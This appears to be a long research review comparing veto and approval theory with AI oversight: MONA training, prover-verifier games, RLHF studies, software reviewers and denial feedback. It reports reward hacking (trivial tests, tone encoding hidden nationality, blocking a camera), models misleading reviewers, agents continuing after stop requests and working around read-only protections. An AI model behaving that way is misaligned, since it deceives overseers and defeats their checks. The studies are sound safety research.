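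The difference between the two decisions makes sense if firms weigh what they could lose. A block stops the whole deal, while a settlement removes only the part the authority objects to. A settlement therefore works much like amendment power, and a firm that expects one loses little by asking for too much. Settlements can deter proposals if they replace unconditional approvals but encourage them if they replace blocks, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

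Mergers come in waves, which could also explain why proposals fall after authorities block some. Authorities probably block more mergers near the peak, when they have more to examine, and proposals would then fall even if the blocks deterred nobody. Seldeslachts and colleagues control for each authority's recent number of mergers and for worldwide changes from year to year, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Three of the four versions of their analysis also use earlier values of the data to separate cause from effect. The standard check on this technique gave a perfect result each time, but it is poor at detecting problems when there are dozens of such values and only 28 authorities.

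The number of proposals also can't show which mergers firms gave up. They may have abandoned harmless ones. They may also have replaced harmful mergers with better ones, as Armstrong and Vickers's model predicts, which would leave the number unchanged and hide a benefit of strict review. *How to Measure the Deterrence Effects of Merger Policy*, by Barros, Clougherty and Seldeslachts, nevertheless argues that the number of proposed mergers is a better indicator of changes in policy than their mix.

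Evidence on whether merger control deters proposals is mixed. Clougherty and Seldeslachts (2011), in *The Deterrence Effects of U.S. Merger Policy Instruments*, compared US industries from 1986 to 1999 and found fewer proposals where the authorities had challenged a larger share of mergers. But Canada did not enforce its merger law before 1985, which makes it close to a comparison case without a veto. Seldeslachts and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Eckbo, who found no evidence that Canadian mergers harmed competition more than American ones. De Bodt, Cousin and colleagues call the direct tests few and in some ways contradictory. They also suggest that firms may postpone deals when they can't predict what regulators will do, so some of the drop in mergers after a block could be temporary.

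### What a proposer needs in order to anticipate rejection

People in these studies knew who would review their proposals and had some idea of what that reviewer wanted. Congress can even judge from the wording of a veto threat how seriously to take it. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) found that bills were more likely to be vetoed when the administration said that the president himself intended to veto them than when it said that his advisers would recommend a veto. An AI agent may not know that it has a reviewer. Its developers have to tell it what needs approval and the reviewer's grounds for refusing it, or train it with the reviewer in place.

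Proposers could also learn from refusals that others receive. In Seldeslachts and colleagues' model, firms revise their view of an authority when they see how it handles other mergers. A language model normally has no access to refusals from earlier sessions or to those that other copies of it received. Denial feedback gives it a record within one session. To carry refusals across sessions, developers have to store them where the model can read them, or use them in training.

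Refusal must also have consequences for the proposer. A firm pays to prepare a merger before it knows the authority's decision. Congress has little time for second attempts, and most vetoed bills go no further. But Oregon's school officials could hold several votes on a budget, and most officials hardly changed theirs after losing one. An AI agent can often ask again within seconds, so a refusal may have almost no consequences for it unless developers limit its attempts or reduce its reward in training when it is refused.

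Developers who supply all three conditions make it possible for an agent to anticipate its reviewer, but they don't determine how the agent will use that ability. Congress used its knowledge of the president to write bills he would sign, bills he couldn't stop and bills he was certain to veto. Developers can run the comparison that Cameron could not. They can give the same agent the same tasks with and without a reviewer and compare what it proposes.

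## Training experiments that use approval as the reward

School officials and merging firms learn from experience what their reviewers will accept. Developers can teach a model this directly by making approval part of its reward in training, and several groups have measured how that reward affects the model's work. The reviewer in these experiments scores the work without blocking any of it, so the results show how approval changes a proposer but not how much harm a veto would prevent.

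### Rewarding the result or the judgement

Suppose developers are training an agent to clean up old branches. They could let it delete some and reward it a month later if nobody has complained. Or they could ask someone, the overseer, to rate each deletion beforehand and use the rating as the reward.

Rewarding results lets the agent find good methods the overseer would not have thought of. But it also reinforces anything that prevents complaints, such as deleting the page where colleagues post them. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers would not want. If the overseer's rating is the reward, deleting the page earns the agent nothing unless she thinks it is a good idea. But an agent trained this way learns her mistakes along with her good judgement.

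Paul Christiano proposed training on ratings of this kind in 2014, in *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose whatever best achieved its goal, whether or not Hugh could see why. Christiano points out that Hugh may well give his highest rating to a mediocre action. A later post, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, assumes a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm and asks whether such a scheme would keep working as AI systems became more capable.

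### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second term, so that training favours the action with the highest value of

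reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer estimates how much an action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to, and this estimate is the approval. A MONA agent can learn long plans because the overseer can approve a step for its part in a plan. But it learns only plans whose steps make sense to her, since training never credits a step with rewards that arrive later.

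The difference between MONA and ordinary training matters for multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps, none of them enough to earn the high reward alone. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests for correctness but doesn't check how much of the problem they cover, and the program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes. Hard tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, the test score counts for a tenth as much as the program's score, and the program would pass 60% of the hard tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the choice of hard tests with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and trivial tests with 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both choices with 0.09. Because this overseer ignores coverage, training with MONA favours neither kind of test.

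Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its reward through that thing. Under ordinary training, an action can affect the agent's reward through every later state and reward. Under MONA, it can do so only through the current state, reward and approval. Because approval still affects the reward, an agent can gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

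### Three environments and one that failed

Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, for the programming task. Google had already trained the model heavily on coding, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each, with the same rewards.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it switched to programs that always return the same value. The MONA agent wrote a correct one-line solution to the sorting problem. It earned less reward overall than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on tests that neither agent had written.

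In the second environment, the same model reviews invented loan applications. It summarises each application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues rigged the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's finances supported that decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second model penalises any mention of nationality in the summary.

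The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English, and to use that tone when making its decision. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. This experiment is weak evidence that training against a monitor teaches a model to hide what the monitor looks for, although such training can have that effect. The model seldom mentioned nationality even before training, and the ordinary agent still used tone in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them.

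The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, although its designers want only one box there. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push in both. An agent trained one step at a time pushed in only one box, as intended. As the researchers trained the agent to account for rewards further ahead, it blocked the camera more often.

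The approval in Camera Dropbox was unusually good because Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a policy that already did the task as intended. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. They also started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this, so MONA does more than make the hack hard to discover, at least in this environment.

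Farquhar and colleagues also describe a test that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other, including codes hidden in their bids, but settled on normal bidding under both ordinary training and MONA. Since ordinary training produced no lasting hack, the auctions could not show whether MONA prevents one.

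### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent's performance depends on how far ahead the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if her approval of an action equals what she would expect to achieve by taking over the task afterwards, the agent will do at least as well as she would alone, because it makes the best choice at each step given her way of continuing. It is certain to reach the best possible result only if the approval reflects the best possible way of continuing. They give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would have scored the move low, so MONA would probably not have taught it. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed too little risk to justify the loss in performance.

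MONA also does not protect against hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Under plan-level approval, a whole plan is one step, so an agent could hide a multi-step hack inside it that MONA would not prevent. Action-level approval avoids this, but it can still allow harmful sequences, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it out. Under MONA, the later email would not increase the reward for reading the file. But if the overseer approved each step on its own, MONA would reinforce all of them.

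The overseer must also avoid basing her approval on the outcomes of the agent's actions. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by the decision it led a separate copy of the model, which was no longer being trained, to make. Hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the rewarded decision. This complicates the case for trying a repair on a copy of the server. If developers used the results of such trials as the approval in training, the agent could learn to arrange those results in ways the reviewer doesn't understand.

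Farquhar and colleagues expect that an option between these extremes will often be best, in which the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without watching it continue. She could also hand the prediction to experts or a betting market. But traders who noticed the coded tone in a loan summary might bet that the agent would score well, and the overseer would then approve a hack she did not understand.

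In a real system, the overseer would often be another model that had learned what to approve. Heath (2026) tried this on a small scale in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. His baseline was a set of results released by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. This confirms that their data match their claims, but it isn't a new replication. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers, which estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and to hacking. He used the difference between the two estimates as the reward.

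Heath's best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original runs took about a million. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, and that most of his results come from single runs. Longer training could bring back either the agent's competence or the hacking.

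### A checker that trains alongside the proposer

MONA keeps the agent from manipulating later judgements, but a judgement of a single piece of work can still be wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, rated how likely each was to be correct.

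At the start of each training round, the researchers trained a verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover, telling it to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earned the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. In either role, it lost a fixed amount of reward for a solution with a below-average rating. The researchers included the latest sneaky solutions in the next verifier's training data, which made that verifier harder to fool.

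Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. They first tested a prover trained only on correctness. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. After the game with a verifier about a thousandth of its size (measured in computing power), the helpful prover solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the prover trained only on correctness. The contractors could judge its solutions about as well as before training. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss in problems solved a legibility tax, and suggest avoiding some of it by letting one model solve the problem freely and a second rewrite the solution for the reader.

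The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the verifier was another ten times smaller, training became unstable and the prover did badly. The prover did well with a verifier its own size, but people found its solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both cases.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's rating alone. In each round, the prover learned to win high ratings with wrong solutions, and they stopped when it was getting fewer than a fifth of its training problems right. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally delayed the drop in accuracy in the next round. It had no clear effect on how well the contractors could judge the work, though that comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws. In the full game, which used the same models and problems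 but included correctness labels, training for approval kept the prover's work checkable. This contrast is the best evidence in the study that the labels mattered.

### Approval that rises without better work

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human approval would have a similar effect on human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training one model to imitate people's judgements and then using its scores to reward another. They applied it to two models with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

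For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they noticed that people usually checked code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The reviewers did not know whether the work came from before or after training.

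| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct work barely changed. The miss rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which problems it failed. In the first row, reviewers were wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two options. Reviewers who checked programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, which made them hard to read, and they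 often passed every test the reviewer wrote. Its wrong answers to the questions had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

However, these results may not apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues had run a control that rewarded correctness itself. Correctness improved and the resulting models misled reviewers far less often, which suggests the training algorithm worked but can't rule out faults in the other rewards. The human judgements in the table still show that a model can change so that people find its errors harder to catch, but they are poor evidence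 of how often standard training causes this. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Even taken at face value, the numbers would not contradict the prover-verifier result. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded correctness as well as approval and kept retraining the verifier on solutions designed to fool it, whereas Wen and colleagues used a fixed stand-in for human approval. The two studies seem to disagree more about rewarding correctness alone, which made work harder to check in Kirchner's study and less misleading in Wen's. But Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, while Kirchner and colleagues measured accuracy on all solutions, including correct ones that had become unreadable.

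### Results from 2026

Newer experiments don't depend on the disputed code and find the same gap between a reviewer's score and the quality of the work, although their reviewers are programs and models rather than people. *LIFT* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow instructions about wording and format, a setup very close to approval by fixed rules. A program gave each response a reward of 1 if it met every instruction and 1/256 if it didn't, but never checked whether the response answered the question.

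The median response shrank from 114 words to 18 over 390 training steps. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. When a prompt asked for quotations nested three deep, one response consisted of little more than quotation marks and numbers, and it earned the full reward. Under a second reward that did not rely on wording alone, the median stayed above 380 words. A short response has fewer chances to break a rule, so the shortening resembles the drift towards timid proposals that the theory predicts when approval is the only reward.

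A reviewer that scores quality can also fail, but more slowly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a conversational model trained only on a reward model's scores. Its results on a separate benchmark improved at first and then declined while the scores kept rising, so someone watching only the scores would not have known when to stop. The researchers saw this both when the model wrote single replies and when it held whole conversations, with the reward averaged over all its replies. In both settings it learned some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once. The researchers add penalties for such habits as training reveals them, which works only for habits that have been detected.

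*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a simpler trick. The researchers were training a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions, and another model judged its output. The model being trained learned to raise its score by praising its own output. In response, the researchers separated the prediction from everything else the model wrote, much as Anthropic hides its agent's explanations from the reviewer. They also based part of the reward on a program that checked whether predictions were correct, which praise couldn't influence.

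Checking answers in this way does not conflict with MONA's rule against basing approval on outcomes. The maths problems and the software predictions each involve a single piece of work and an answer fixed in advance, so the agent has no earlier step in which it could tamper with the check. In the programming task, by contrast, the agent wrote the tests itself. Developers can therefore safely reward an agent's proposed actions for correctness when the agent did not help set the standard they have to meet. For a request like the branch clean-up, no such standard exists before someone looks at the branches, so the reward has to come from the overseer's judgement.

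## Tests of software reviewers and of agents that have been refused

The reviewers in the training experiments changed the model itself. A software reviewer can also work with a finished model by refusing a plan, giving its objections and waiting for a better version. Whether this helps depends on how good the reviewer's decisions are and how the agent responds to a refusal. Researchers have mostly tested these two factors separately.

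### A plan that needed three drafts

Subbarao Kambhampati and his co-authors call one version of this loop LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and external critics check it and return any failures to the model as feedback for the next draft. A plan that leaves the loop has passed every critic, so any errors left are ones that all the critics missed. More rounds therefore help only if the critics can tell good plans from bad ones.

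*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind in commercial use. Its agents run experiments on recommendation models, which choose what an online service shows its users. One agent proposes an experiment, and a second, the Auditor, reviews the proposal before the experiment uses any computing time. The Auditor can block a proposal and explain why but doesn't rewrite it, so this is veto-only review with denial feedback.

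One proposal was meant to combine the improvements from two earlier models. The first draft added a component from the second model to the first. It passed the automatic checks, which look for required information, valid references and matching versions. The Auditor then read the code of both models and found that the first model already had this component, so the proposal would only have repeated the first model.

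The proposer rewrote the plan around a different part of the second model. The Auditor blocked this draft too, because it inserted the new part in the wrong place and tested only whether the part was active, not whether the rankings improved. The third draft corrected both mistakes and passed, about 27 minutes after the first request for review. In another case, the Auditor noticed that a proposal to correct one of a model's predictions targeted the wrong one, and the proposer needed only one revision.

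The automatic checks missed these mistakes because they can confirm that a reference points to real code but not that the code does what the proposal claims. However, we can't estimate from two cases chosen to illustrate review how often the Auditor blocks a sound proposal or approves a flawed one. Yang and colleagues also report that 560 of 636 completed experiments produced a model that ranked items better than the one the business started from. Since every proposal needed the Auditor's approval, this success rate doesn't show how much the Auditor contributed.

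### When a reviewing model may overrule the agent

Some systems let the reviewer amend proposals. In the simple theory of one proposer and one reviewer, the reviewer uses this power to get her own ideal outcome. A reviewing model may be wrong about which outcome is best, so its amendments can make good proposals worse. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) measured how often this happens.

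In each of Ali's tasks, an agent must choose, from seven options, the best overall that stays within a fixed limit, such as a budget. Ali prepared three kinds of proposal: the correct option, an option that breaks the limit, and an option that respects the limit but isn't the best. A reviewing model saw the task and the proposal, then recommended either the proposed option or a different one.

Ali then applied two rules to the same recommendation. Under broad override, the recommendation always replaces the agent's choice. Under the evidence gate, it replaces the choice only if the reviewer has correctly shown that the agent's choice breaks the limit and that its own recommendation doesn't. A program checks the reviewer's figures against the task's data.

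The reviewers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small. In one set of tasks they compared policies by how well each suited seven invented people, and in the other, sets of public projects. The table shows how they handled 96 proposals of each kind under broad override.

| Tasks and reviewer | Best choices it replaced with worse ones | Acceptable choices it replaced with the best one | The gate does better if the share of best choices is above |
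|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 2 | 2% |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 6 | 7% |
| Projects, Qwen | 57 | 49 | 46% |
| Projects, Mistral | 39 | 84 | 68% |

The evidence gate would have left all these proposals alone, because none of them broke the limit. It therefore prevents everything in the second column and gives up everything in the third. Among proposals that respect the limit, let c be the share that are already the best choice. For Qwen on the project tasks, the gate gives more best choices when

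57c > 49(1 − c)

which holds when c is above 46%. On proposals that did break the limit, the gate lost almost nothing. It blocked two of Qwen's useful repairs on the project tasks and none in the other three rows.

With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, fewer final choices breached the limit under the gate than under broad override. The difference ranged from 1 to 28.5 percentage points across both models and both sets of tasks. A developer who cares mainly about avoiding breaches might therefore prefer the gate, even where broad override would find the best option more often.

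Ali also had each model write its own proposals for the 96 policy tasks and review them in a separate call, so the results can be compared with no review. Eight of Qwen's original proposals were the best choice. Under broad override, its review replaced seven of them with worse choices and corrected two other proposals, so Qwen would have done better without a reviewer. Mistral's review replaced all four of its best choices with worse ones but corrected six other proposals. With the gate, Qwen's review corrected one proposal and kept all eight best choices, while Mistral's results didn't change.

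A reviewer that has to recommend something may change a proposal for no good reason. In a further test on 48 policy tasks, Ali asked the reviewer to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the decision. Neither Qwen nor Mistral ever escalated. Qwen now kept most proposals: all 48 of the best choices, all 48 that it could have improved and 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best choices with worse ones, and three of its replacements broke the limit, but it also brought 47 of the 48 violations back within the limit.

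Both models are far weaker than current frontier models, each reviewed proposals from a copy of itself, and the tasks had known answers. A stronger reviewer would probably spoil fewer good proposals. But a developer can't choose a rule from the reviewer's accuracy alone, because the result also depends on how often the agent is right. Ali suggests a narrow gate where a program can check a duty from a short record, and broader authority where the agent is rarely right and the reviewer has been shown to improve its choices. In the branch example, a narrow gate might let the reviewer remove a branch from the deletion if the reviewer can show that the branch is on the shared server, but not choose other branches to delete.

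### A reviewer that approved everything

In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) put a language model at the end of automated scientific workflows, where each result needed its approval before release. They tested three models separately in this role. The models reviewed 846 results in total and approved all of them, including 44 invalid results each.

The models' instructions explain much of this. A controlling program sent the reviewer only results with no open problem, and the reviewer's instructions were to approve such results. But Acharya and colleagues had planted faults, such as silent numerical errors, that the program's required checks often missed, so a result could be invalid and still have no open problem. All the invalid results that the models approved came from a version of the system that ran only the required checks.

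A pilot with an earlier prompt had the opposite result. The reviewer answered "uncertain" whenever the optional checks had not run, and the system released nothing. That answer was reasonable, since the optional checks were the ones that could find many of the planted faults. But it did not make the program run them, and Acharya and colleagues revised the prompt so that a missing optional check was no longer a reason to withhold approval.

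Comparisons without a reviewing model show how much the missing checks mattered. Each version had to produce 120 results.

| How the program used the optional checks | Valid results released | Invalid results released |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran them | 83 | 37 |
| Ran them on every result | 112 | 0 |
| Ran them where it estimated a high risk | 100 | 0 |
| Ran them at random, about as often | 101 | 3 |

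Adding the reviewing model to the first version changed none of its releases. Using the risk estimates cut the optional checks by about a third, but the experiment was too small to show that this was better than choosing which checks to skip at random. The same team designed the faults and the checks, so real checks would probably miss more faults.

Acharya and colleagues make no claim about how well the models can review, because the prompt left the models little to decide. A perfect approval rate can therefore come from the reviewer's instructions alone. The reviewer would have been more useful if it could have ordered the missing checks, which fits Han's conclusion about the value of new evidence.

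### Refusals with and without reasons

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a reviewer stops an action. The reviewer is a program that checks every tool call against written rules before the call runs. For example, one rule requires that an order belongs to the customer who wants to change it, and another that the customer has confirmed the change. Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the program allows a call only if the rules permit it.

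The agents handled simulated customer service requests for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five models from the Qwen family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions. In the first, no reviewer checked their calls. In the second, an agent whose call was refused learned only that the call had not run. In the third, it also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

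| | No reviewer | Bare denial | Denial feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | none | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions the agent later completed properly | none | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Sessions in which a judge found a breach | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Without a reviewer, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and with one they carried out none. Agents that received bare denials completed fewer tasks than agents with no reviewer, by a margin too large to put down to chance. With feedback, the drop was smaller and could be chance. The two-point advantage of feedback over a bare denial could also be chance (p = 0.13), so the experiment doesn't establish that giving reasons helps agents finish their tasks.

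Feedback had a clearer effect on what agents did next. Agents given a bare denial tried each refused action 1.6 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for agents given feedback. Agents with feedback also attempted fewer different forbidden actions, which accounts for about half of the drop in blocked calls. The reason given for one refusal may have taught the agent to avoid other forbidden actions in the same session. The difference could also be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once per condition.

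Sankar and colleagues count a recovery when an agent meets the missing requirement and then completes the refused action. The increase from 34 to 48 recoveries is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but even with feedback, agents recovered fewer than one refused action in ten. Many refused actions should stay refused. For example, 313 of the 1,702 blocked calls broke outright prohibitions, such as the airline's cancellation rules, and nothing the agent did next could have made them acceptable.

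Four of the five models completed more tasks with feedback than with bare denials, by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The largest model completed fewer with feedback, 71.2% against 75.9%. Feedback can't explain most of that difference, because 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare denials involved no refusal when it attempted them in the feedback condition.

Feedback might also help an agent make a bad proposal look acceptable. LeanGuard leaves little room for this because it checks records that the agent can't write. An agent gains nothing by claiming that the customer has confirmed, since the confirmation has to come from a separate screen. (In the experiment, another model simulated this screen and sometimes made mistakes.) The rules cover only part of the companies' policies, however, so Sankar and colleagues also had a model judge each session against the full policy.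 It found breaches slightly more often with feedback than with bare denials, but the difference could easily be chance, and the judge was often wrong.

A reviewer that explains a refusal could also suggest a correction, if it can find one. After the experiment, Sankar and colleagues looked for permitted versions of the 1,613 calls that had broken a rule. In 252 cases the problem was a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, and the program found a permitted correction for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so nobody knows how they would have responded. The other refused calls needed something an edit can't supply, such as the customer's consent or an earlier step.

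Explaining a refusal also does little to help an agent if the rules leave no permitted way to do the job. Sankar and colleagues ran a second test in which attackers tried to misdirect the agents, and the rules allowed agents to read records but not to change them. The attackers' direct instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. The agents' success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, even though every refusal came with feedback. The agents did as well as before only on the telephone company's tasks, which seldom required changes.

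### Whether agents stop when told to

LeanGuard's agents could not carry out a refused call. When a refusal only notifies the agent, or leaves it another way to do the same thing, the outcome depends on how the agent reacts. That situation is closer to Overman and Bayati's game, in which the human cannot override an agent that chooses to act.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a valid login to a server and asked them to check its free disk space. When they connected, the server displayed a notice that prohibited automated access and asked AI agents to disconnect and tell their operator. Nothing prevented the agents from continuing, but four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, while GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A fifth model, Llama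 3.3, rarely got as far as reading the notice.

The agents distinguished between kinds of notice. When the server only asked them to slow down or gave a general warning, none withdrew, although none mentioned the warning to the operator either. Other instructions also affected whether some agents withdrew. In a small earlier test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials, but in only one of five when its instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o-mini withdrew every time, with or without that statement.

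Stopping an agent that had already begun its work was harder. Munirathinam asked the two OpenAI models to halt while they were partway through a routine server inspection, and they finished the inspection in all 40 trials. In half of the trials the request appeared in the output of the agent's latest command, and no agent mentioned it. In the other half it arrived as a message in the conversation, and every agent acknowledged it but carried on. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the request appeared in a command's output, so not all models behave this way.

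In a final test, six models worked on a simulated task. They stopped in response to the notice to stop in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. When the program running the agent checked for the notice and ended the session itself, all 120 runs stopped. The design guaranteed this result, so it confirms only that the program worked.

These requests differ from an ordinary refusal because the agents' commands continued to succeed. An agent can overlook a notice at the end of a successful result more easily than a call that didn't run. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Still, an agent that acknowledges a request and then carries on is a problem for any system that includes an instruction to stop in its denial feedback. If stopping matters, the developer needs a program that ends the run.

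In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three newer models: Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had another model continue it by playing the user and the computer. In one scenario, the agent had to change a file, but the computer rejected the change because the file was read-only. A judging model then decided whether the agent had tried to get the protected content changed anyway.

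It had done so in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. But when the computer rejected an agent's own login and a colleague's was available nearby, agents used the colleague's in only one to six sessions out of 100. The rate for using a colleague's login may be too low, because in some sessions the agent never came across it.

A file could be read-only as a deliberate protection or by mistake, and the agents tended to treat it as a mistake to fix. To remove this ambiguity, Lim and Neo repeated the 100 sessions with a rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions.

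| Sessions out of 100 in which the agent pressed on | No rule | Rule stated in advance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87–94 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87–94 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 87–94 | 13 |

Two of the models stopped pressing on entirely once it was clear that the protection was deliberate, so most of the pressing on was not defiance. Kimi K3's 13 sessions are harder to excuse. In one of them, its reasoning described the rule as a hard constraint and then concluded that the model needed to work around it.

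A single model simulated the computer in these sessions and judged the results, and it comes from the same developer as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a person who checked some of the verdicts in this scenario agreed with all eight that could be decided. The tested models voiced a suspicion that they were in a test in only five of the main experiment's 900 sessions, and they never said outright that they were being evaluated.

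### Whether to tell the agent why

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, argue that a model should not be told when its tool calls are blocked. In their system, a model plans a series of tool calls and a separate program decides which may run. The model never sees these decisions and can't distinguish a blocked call from one that failed for a technical reason. If it could see them, they argue, it could vary its requests until it found the limits of the policy. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to the visible behaviour of twelve defences for language models and broke through them with success rates above 90%.

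Those attackers set out to defeat the defences, but most agents that are refused are only trying to finish a task. Hiding the refusal from such an agent may make it more persistent. When a call fails in Guerin and Guerin's system, a planning model may try other settings, switch to another tool or skip the step. If a blocked call looks like a failed one, an agent will naturally try again in another way. Lim and Neo's agents did this after a refusal they took for a fault, and Sankar and colleagues' agents repeated refused actions more often when given no reason. If the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes, every extra attempt gives a bad action another chance to pass.

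Keeping the reason for a refusal secret also doesn't stop a model from learning. A model that requests a file and doesn't get it can compare the failed request with ones that succeeded, though it learns more slowly this way than it would from a stated reason.

The case for secrecy is stronger when an agent could appear to address the reason for a refusal without actually doing so. If a reviewing model explains that it objects to how a command looks, the agent learns what to disguise. But it is safe to explain that a program refused an action because the customer hasn't confirmed, since the agent can only satisfy the program by getting the confirmation. Developers can therefore state reasons freely when the reviewer relies on facts that the agent can't fake, but they should be more careful when it relies on the agent's wording or on evidence that the agent chose to gather.

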